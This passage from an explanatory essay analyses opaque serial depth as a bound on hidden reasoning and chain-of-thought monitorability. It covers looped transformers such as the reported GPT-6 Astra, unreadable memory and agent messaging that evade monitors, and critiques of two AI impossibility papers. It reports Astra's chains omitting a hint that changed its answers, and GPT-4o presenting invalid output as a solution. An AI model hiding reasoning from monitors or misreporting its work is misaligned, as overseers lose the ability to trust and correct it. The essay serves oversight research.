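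The argument uses a limit on one pass to draw a conclusion about a whole run. It limits the number of hidden steps between one readable token and the next, but the total number of steps can grow for as long as the system keeps writing. For this limit to hold throughout a run, results from the last layer of one pass must have no route to the first layer of another except through readable text.

### Counting the steps

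The theorem that places a forward pass in TC0 doesn't give the number of hidden steps for any real model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined a measure that does. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, chose not to count layers, because there is no agreed definition of a layer. They break the network down into gates instead. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. For a network f with S parameters,

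Depth(f) = the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes f with a number of gates polynomial in S

The size limit rules out gigantic tables of answers. Each gate takes at most two inputs, unlike the majority gates of TC0, so n numbers have to be added in pairs, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds.

The small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

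1. In the first hidden layer, each unit does one multiplication and one ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each unit does a multiplication (1), a sum of four products (2) and a ReLU (1), which makes 4.
3. The output takes a multiplication (1) and a sum of four products (2), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four units in a layer run in parallel, so width affects depth only through the sums. With eight units per layer, each of the two sums would take one more step, raising the bound to 11.

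The opaque serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest path through it that avoids every value marked as readable. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the length is counted afresh from each one. A run of a million tokens therefore has the same opaque serial depth as its deepest single pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives the upper bound on depth that the oversight argument needs. Like Bunn's ceiling on the entropy of life, this bound is safe because it can be too high but not too low.

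Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Bound on opaque serial depth | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

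In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers read only the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four read the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into a token at the end adds 48 steps, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the text length adds only eight steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times its depth.

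Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds from a model's code. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand counts because it misses some shortcuts. The program gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They take this as a sign that mixtures of experts are shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model also had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and its depth was calculated for a text of 512 tokens instead of 128,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

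### When the intermediate results are unreadable

The same method shows how depth grows, up to constant factors, in other kinds of system. Let L be the number of layers, D the width of each layer and K the number of steps in a chain of thought.

| System | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that writes readable tokens | (L + T) log D |
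| Transformer with an unreadable chain | K L (log T + log D) |
| Any of these with unreadable lasting memory | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

A transformer layer sums across its width D and across the T tokens of the text, which takes log D and log T steps respectively, and a path goes through L layers. A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so a path through it can move either up a layer or along to the next token. The path makes at most L moves up and T moves along, and each move takes about log D steps.

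In an unreadable chain, the model feeds its final vector back in as input instead of writing a token, so all K passes belong to one path. If Gemma 3 1B wrote a thousand words of reasoning, its opaque serial depth would still be at most 4,490. If it fed back a thousand unreadable vectors instead, the bound would rise to about 4.5 million.

The entry for recurrent networks is too high for some of them, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out. Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, updates its hidden state with a rule of the form

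hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ don't depend on the hidden state. Two such updates combine into one of the same form:

hₜ = (aₜ aₜ₋₁) hₜ₋₂ + (aₜ bₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish in about log₂ T rounds, as with the rearrangements of five cups. Engineers normally run Mamba one token at a time, but this doesn't change its depth, which is a property of the function. So Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

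Memory that lasts from one run to the next removes the bound altogether if people can't read it. Suppose a system stores vectors, and each run reads them, works on them in one forward pass of depth d and writes new ones back. If mₖ is the number of hidden steps behind the memory after k writes, then

mₖ ≤ mₖ₋₁ + d, and so mₖ ≤ k d

The possible depth of hidden reasoning grows each time a run writes a vector to memory, and neither the number of layers nor the length of the context window limits the number of writes, k. A thousand short runs could put millions of hidden steps behind a stored vector, even if every run also wrote clear text. Memory that people can read does not add to this depth. Someone who logs the number of writes can still calculate a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

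### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which values count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the value alone. They also suggest considering what training optimized the value for, since a model that learned to imitate human writing will probably use words much as people do.

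Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a fixed rule. A model's outputs count as readable under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as continuous vectors, invented tokens or blends of several tokens.
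- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data, for example as an encoding of its internal activity.

"Readable" here means that the outputs began as human language, whether or not a person can understand them now. Developers may not train the model by sending training signals backwards through the tokens, as if they were another layer of the network. Ordinary reinforcement learning is deliberately allowed, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow in practice, so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it.

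For a standard transformer with L layers of width d and a text of S tokens, the depth under this rule is roughly

L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers of width 1,152 and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954.

That is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, because the two groups allow different gates. Sheffield and colleagues' gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do several multiplications and additions. The small network of depth 9 has a depth of only 1 under their rule, because it has only one input, so one gate can replace the whole network. A depth figure therefore means little without the method used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies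 that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

By this formula, depth grows much faster with the number of layers than with the length of the text. A model with 100 layers of width 16,384 and a text of a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text would raise the depth to only 9,400, while doubling the number of layers would raise it to 18,600.

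Sheffield and colleagues find that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year and split it in the usual way between model size and data, depth would rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A switch to unreadable reasoning chains could multiply depth by a thousand at once.

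### Where the boundary lies

Sheffield and colleagues apply their measure to whole AI systems, including large groups of agents and agents that store memories. If the memories and messages are all readable text, the entire system has the same depth as one forward pass at the maximum context length. A context manager that replaces old text with a summary doesn't increase the depth either.

These additions lift or change many of the limits on a single pass, but they don't affect opaque serial depth because each passes on its results as text. If the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged only ordinary text, the group had no more opaque serial depth than the agent with the most. The agents may still have written more than people could read, and oversight on this scale needs automatic monitors, which make mistakes.

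If agents exchange unreadable vectors, the longest chain of such messages determines the depth. The same applies to a system that retrains itself repeatedly during a run, since the weights carry unreadable results from one pass to another. Training between runs doesn't count, because Sheffield and colleagues treat it as the developer changing the system from outside.

The boundary also excludes people and computers that the model reaches through tool calls. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes more sequential steps than any forward pass, and those steps don't appear in the chain of thought. Excluding these steps makes sense for a measure of hidden reasoning within models, since people can inspect a program and log what it does. But a low depth figure doesn't show that every long calculation in a run went through the model's own text, so an overseer also needs the programs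 and their logs.

Within the boundary, the count can also include steps that hardly matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any complicated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Leaving the procedure out shortens the model's longest path by 25%, presumably because other calculations run alongside it.

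The measure also misses some changes that matter. A thousand agents that share unreadable data can do a thousand times as much hidden work as one agent, but the path need not be much longer because they work in parallel. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore asks companies to describe how their agents communicate as well as report depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure for this purpose, the largest amount of computation a system does without any readable text in between.

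### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a dispute broke out over the depth of OpenAI's upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token.

Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow how their models reasoned.

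OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's statement that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

This statement rules out an unreadable chain of hundreds of passes for each token. It allows a larger increase in depth than it may appear to, because the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If they were two-thirds as deep as GPT-4, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be three times as deep as they were. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible. The guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* is that Astra makes three or four loops.

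A limit on hidden reasoning for each token also does not necessarily limit it over a whole run. A transformer stores each layer's results for every token, and the same layer uses them when processing later tokens. If a looped model stores each loop's results separately, information about a token can only move upwards through the layers, as in an ordinary transformer. But some designs save memory by letting several loops share storage.

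Suppose a model runs ten loops for each token but has room to store the results of only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the first loop for the next token reads the sixth loop's results. Those results can pass through six more loops before the following token reads them. After 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden path goes through about 6,000 loops, although no token went through more than ten. Geiping and colleagues proposed this kind of design in 2025, and Sheffield and colleagues agree that its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

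The reports about Astra don't establish that it shares storage in this way. Pachocki's figure would rule out such sharing if "the computation graph" covers a whole run, but not if it covers a single token, and he doesn't specify which he means.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thought the alarm was mostly hype. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B sends its text through the same 22 layers twice, which makes it about as deep as an ordinary 44-layer model without the extra weights. Raschka argued that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as any additional layer does, and doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but a bigger model without loops may too.

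Monitors learn less from Astra's chains of thought than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that differ only in their loops.

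### Tasks that models solve without a chain

Depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but real models can fall far below that limit. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, one gate can combine two rearrangements of five cups, so combining a list of 128 needs a depth of only seven. Their formula gives any four-layer transformer a depth of at least 68. Yet the four-layer models that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought could combine only about 30 rearrangements. Researchers therefore have to measure how much hidden reasoning a model can do.

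*Think Fast*, published by Gould and colleagues in June 2026, compares how often models succeed at tasks without a chain of thought to how long people need for the same tasks. By fitting a curve to the results, it estimates each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 the horizon was 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to about an hour. Until then, the horizon had doubled roughly once a year.

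Astra was too good for the test. When researchers ran it on 37 of the benchmarks, it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so those ten no longer showed where it would start to fail. The estimate for short-answer tasks then depended heavily on how they handled this problem:

| Treatment of the benchmarks | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, all failed | 19 minutes |
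| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered | 9 minutes |

The researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. The imaginary benchmarks rest on the untested assumption that Astra would fail every task that takes people two hours or more. All three estimates are well above 3 minutes, but they don't support a precise growth rate. Averages also hide large differences between tasks, since Astra's horizon was under a minute on some number puzzles and crosswords.

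The *Think Fast* results suggest that even doubling the depth can matter a great deal. Across open models, the horizon doubled with each increase of about 30% in the number of layers, although the researchers are not very confident in this figure. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long, and tripling it would make the horizon about eighteen times as long. A 3-minute horizon would grow to roughly 19 and 55 minutes respectively, close to the estimates for Astra. But models with more layers usually also have more weights and more training, and a loop adds no weights.

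Width also helps. Adding 500 counting tokens after each question raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Like other filler tokens, these add width but hardly any depth.

Rohan Subramani tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that need several facts in a row. The instructions told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of questions starts from a capital city. The model has to recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Harder versions describe the city in a more roundabout way. These are the percentages of correct answers:

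| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its name, Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river in Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of the 24 questions. Subramani made up many of them for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The results led Subramani to suspect that looping is especially good for hidden serial reasoning, perhaps because each loop gives the model another chance to look up a fact in its early layers. But the two models differ in many ways, so the experiment can't confirm this.

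Subramani also points out that the questions Astra failed would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. A 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can silently do any reasoning that takes a person that long. The time a person needs measures overall difficulty, much of which may come from the knowledge required or from work that a model can do in parallel.

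### What the visible text leaves out

Even a reliable depth figure gives only a minimum amount of writing. Suppose a task needs N steps in sequence, and each forward pass can do at most d. A model that writes t tokens before its final pass has made t + 1 passes, so

t ≥ N/d − 1

For a task of a million steps and a depth d of 1,954, the model has to write at least 511 tokens. Those tokens must carry the intermediate results that later passes need, but the inequality doesn't require them to include the model's reasons, its goals or any alternatives it considered. For a task that needs fewer than d steps, the model doesn't have to write anything.

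It is also hard to say which tasks exceed d. Under widely believed conjectures, some kinds of planning need more depth than any shallow circuit has. But the Gemma 3 bounds are in the thousands, and nobody has calculated how many sequential steps a particular harmful plan would take. Without that number, a model's depth can't show that the model would have to write the plan down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable value shows a computation at only one moment. Some diffusion language models have low opaque serial depth because each draft is ordinary text. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

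Experiments are needed to tell whether the text is complete and honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the testers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to a solution or predict some property of the result. These particular tests don't ask Astra to hide anything.

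At most chain lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some empty or nearly so, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI concludes that Astra has both less need and less inclination to put its reasoning into words, though depth is relevant only to the need.

The gap mostly closed with longer chains, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, about health questions, a hint changed Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain didn't mention the hint. Such a chain can be in clear English, and it doesn't change the model's opaque serial depth. On the same questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often than Sol's, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra.

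Redwood Research's proposal asks companies for two separate kinds of evidence. Companies would have outsiders verify the depth of all their models near the frontier, including those never released outside the company. They would also regularly test whether their models can be made to reason without showing it, and let independent experts check the results and run their own experiments.

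## Checking two published impossibility claims

Many people took two papers from mid-2025 as evidence that language models can't do complicated work. One paper bases its limit on a theorem about computing time, and the other on tests with puzzles. The five-step procedure for judging a limit works on both, provided that each argument is first stated in its strongest form.

### The budget of a single pass

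*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts from the sound observation that the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the length of the input and the size of the model, not on how hard the question is. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether the user wants an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

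At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. A pass over N tokens takes about N²·d operations, where d is the length of the vector that represents each token.
2. Some tasks need more steps than that. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that, with enough extra time, a computer can solve problems that no program can solve within a given time limit.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
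4. The model therefore can't carry out such a task, and if its answer is right, it is right by accident.

The paper's theorem concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N. If the task takes on the order of n³ steps or more, "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

The worked figure doesn't fit the formula. For this model d is 3,072, so N²·d comes to less than 900,000 for 17 tokens, or about 25 million over the model's 28 layers. The measured count is more than 4,000 times larger. It is almost exactly two operations per token for each of the model's 3.21 billion weights:

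2 × 17 × 3.21 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.09 × 10¹¹

This part of the work grows in proportion to N. Sikka and Sikka leave it out because context windows are now much longer than d, which is reasonable for very long prompts but not for a prompt of 17 tokens. The value of d also affects when the theorem could apply. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only if n is larger than d, so a task of size 1,000 that takes n³ steps stays within the paper's budget for this model.

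A large enough total number of operations doesn't make a task possible. The circuit results limit how many operations can happen in sequence, so they are a better basis than the total for a limit on one pass.

In its examples, the paper also mistakes the number of steps one method takes for the number the task requires. One task is to list every string of k tokens, which takes at least 2^k steps if there are two tokens to choose from. Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't count the strings either, although the count is simply 2^k. Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81.

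Sikka and Sikka's most developed example is checking that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. There are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and they write that a checker who uses no heuristics or approximations must compare them all. However, in 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that needs only about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million. That is less than half a percent of the operations in the 17-token pass. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that hard tasks exist, but their theorem doesn't show that any of these examples is one.

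### From the pass to the agent

The proof covers only one forward pass. Sikka and Sikka extend it to agents in a few sentences. They argue that any task for a language model can also be given to an agent, that some of these tasks take more than N²·d operations, and that agents therefore can't do them. They keep the same limit on operations for agents, although an agent runs many passes and can start programs.

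The missing term is the number of passes. Let T be the number of tokens in a run, c the most operations that any one token takes, and X_tools the number of operations in the programs that the agent starts. Counting operations then rules out a task that needs X of them only if

X > T·c + X_tools

Each token that the small Llama model writes adds at least 6.4 billion operations. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens. Even this Llama would perform more than 8 × 10²⁰ operations to write that many.

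When the task is to list strings, the model's computation also grows with the length of the list. There are 1,024 strings of ten tokens, and the list takes more than 10,000 tokens to write, so the model runs more than 10,000 passes. For strings of thirty tokens, the list would exceed 30 billion tokens. The model would reach its output limit long before finishing, but that limit doesn't come from N²·d.

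Calling a program can change the result even more. An agent can write a short script for the Held–Karp method, and an ordinary computer can answer the 20-city question within minutes. The model has to write the script correctly and read the answer, but the 420 million steps run outside it.

Sikka and Sikka consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They "intuitively" doubt that these models escape the limit, and promise a more rigorous analysis later. They give two reasons. The first is that every token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single step may need more computation than that operation provides. Some tasks do have such steps, but many long calculations consist of very easy ones. In the Towers of Hanoi, which they mention as a task that takes exponential time, choosing each move takes very little computation.

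Their second reason is that models can't write enough reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a good argument, but it depends on T, which doesn't appear in the theorem, so it has to be made separately for each task and token limit.

### Agents that check agents

Sikka and Sikka also argue that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work. They reason that if a task exceeds the budget, checking the result will generally exceed it too, and that the second agent has the same budget as the first.

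Their own example of matrix multiplication is a counterexample. In a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, a checker tests whether C is the product of A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. For n = 1,000, computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty of these checks take 60 million and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

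Other checks do take a lot of computation, and this part of the paper's argument holds. No known method quickly confirms, on every map, that a route is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka also mention verifying hardware and software, where the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. A device with 100 on/off components has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any agent or computer to check one by one. Adding a second agent with the same tools and token limit doesn't make such an exhaustive check feasible.

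The corrected count can also expose a false report. Suppose an agent built on the small Llama model has no tools, writes 1,000 tokens and reports that it compared all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. It has performed roughly 6 × 10¹² operations, so the report can't be true, even if the route it recommends is the shortest.

Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, took the claim further, describing the level of complexity in question as "pretty low". It also quotes Vishal Sikka, who told Wired that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that components built around the model can overcome it. According to the paper itself, several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

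Web Directions' *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs* blames headline writers and treats the paper as a careful result about the forward pass. That is too generous, because the paper itself overreaches by naming agents in its theorem.

### Four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports experiments and proves no theorem. The researchers gave models puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move.

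| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Reasoning models fail at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers on a line | (n + 1)² − 1 | n = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their n talent agents, without exposing an actor to a rival agent | grows roughly with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
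| Blocks World | restack n blocks in a given order | grows roughly with n | 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. No model could use tools. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

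On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Several observations suggest that running out of tokens doesn't fully explain this collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference on Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. In Towers of Hanoi with ten disks, which requires 1,023 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 100. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

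### Did the models run out of room?

Two replies in June 2025 attributed much of the collapse to the length of the answers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, allowed ten tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
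| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model can list the Tower of Hanoi moves for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, use eight tokens per move and also put the limit at thirteen disks. They write that this limit matches the failures Shojaee and colleagues reported, but those failures began at seven or eight disks, where the list takes less than a twentieth of the available tokens. Even if a model first spends 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on reasoning, as Khan and colleagues say it may, the moves for twelve disks still fit.

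Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would end there to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some of the incomplete answers, but not an illegal move a tenth of the way through, because stopping early doesn't introduce illegal moves.

Accumulated small errors better explain the Towers of Hanoi results. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if errors are independent, it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

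DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none of the nine-disk ones. A nine-disk puzzle takes about twice as many moves, so if errors were independent, the success rate would be about 18.2% squared, or 3.3%. That is an average of less than one success in 25 attempts, so independent errors would often produce a score of zero. *A model of errors in transformers* found a similar pattern of errors in a test that labelled the disks in random order, so the pattern there didn't depend on memorized solutions.

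Shojaee and colleagues answered that randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But a model with no randomness can still make mistakes, and it will repeat them on every attempt. Two other findings are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Claude's first error came before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, but the tested models mostly failed.

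Part of the River Crossing test was faulty. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. The failures on the three-pair puzzles, which are solvable, remain.

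### The same puzzles with a program

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's tests, answered with very high accuracy, as did Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, each in under 5,000 tokens. The full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a proper statistical estimate.

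Khan and colleagues at Pfizer compared River Crossing with and without a Python interpreter. Without the interpreter, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on five pairs with a boat for three, and in some conversations wrote that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". Both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved every case they tried from two to five pairs when they had the interpreter, usually with a program that searched all possible crossings.

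With twenty pairs and a four-person boat, that search takes too long. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule of thumb and presented its invalid output as the solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it simulated the crossings, found the error, and switched to a method that worked. These few conversations show that a tool can help a model succeed past the point of the reported collapse, but not how often. GPT-4o's failure also shows that access to an interpreter doesn't help if the model never checks what it has run.

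Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could produce one without working anything out. The researchers accept that tools make AI systems more helpful but deny that tools improve their reasoning.

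That is a legitimate reason to keep tools out of the experiment, but excluding them limits the result to models that must carry out every step in text. The measurements don't show whether an agent with an interpreter would solve the same puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't execute steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code. But writing a short recursive program is a different ability from carrying out its 32,767 moves in text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the program even though it couldn't carry out the moves.

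### What newer models do

Later work found that the collapse still occurs, but at a different level of complexity. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on Blocks World tasks. They listed the blocks in the way and dealt with them one by one, and the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the plan's complexity. The models Apple tested had cut their reasoning short on hard puzzles, but the Gemini results show that not all language models do so.

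*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, such as GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, on nine puzzles, including Towers of Hanoi. It still finds limits that set in as the puzzles grow. Both studies appeared in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so neither shows where the latest models fail.

GPT-4.1-mini solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi without error when the system took a vote on every move. This shows that how a system is organized can matter more than which model it uses.

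### How to recognize each error

Sikka and Sikka's error is in the mathematics, where they apply a limit on one forward pass to agents. Shojaee and colleagues made an error in the design of their experiment. They observed whole runs under one set of rules and generalized from the points at which those runs failed.

When a theorem is applied too broadly, the conclusion usually refers to something that is not counted in the proof. "Agent" appears in the Sikkas' theorem, but no quantity in the proof changes when an agent writes another thousand tokens or starts a program. The same argument would apply to an ordinary computer processor, which performs a small, fixed number of operations per clock tick, whatever program it is running. If a limit on one step were a limit on the whole run, no computer could finish a task that takes more than one tick.

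Lower bounds need a separate check because a claim that a task "takes n³ steps" may describe only the fastest known or most familiar method, and a faster method would invalidate the argument. A proof that some hard tasks exist also doesn't show that the task at hand is one of them.

An unusual definition is another warning sign. Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model couldn't have carried out the calculation behind it. Web Directions gives a similar example from a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who proved that hallucination is inevitable. They define it as any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function exactly, and by that standard a pocket calculator would count as hallucinating too. They also state that the theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside information about the function. Authors often put such exceptions near the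 end, after the theorem that gets quoted, so a judge should look for them there.

When a measurement is taken to show more than it does, the supposed limit tends to move even though the task stays the same. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed on Blocks World with four blocks. With ordinary random sampling, it solved 44% of those puzzles and didn't fail completely until thirty blocks. The weights and the puzzle were identical, so four blocks can't have been a limit on what the model could do.

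Shojaee and colleagues' explanation of their results may also weaken the claim that the barrier is "fundamental". Claude made about 100 correct moves in Towers of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If that is the reason, different training could remove the barrier.

Scoring can also create an apparent limit. Anyone judging the claim should check whether every test item has a solution, whether one slip in a thousand steps counts as total failure, and which channels the experimenters closed. If the deployed system has those channels open, the measured failure point doesn't carry over to it, and someone has to rerun the test with them open.

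## Testing and stating a limit for a deployed system

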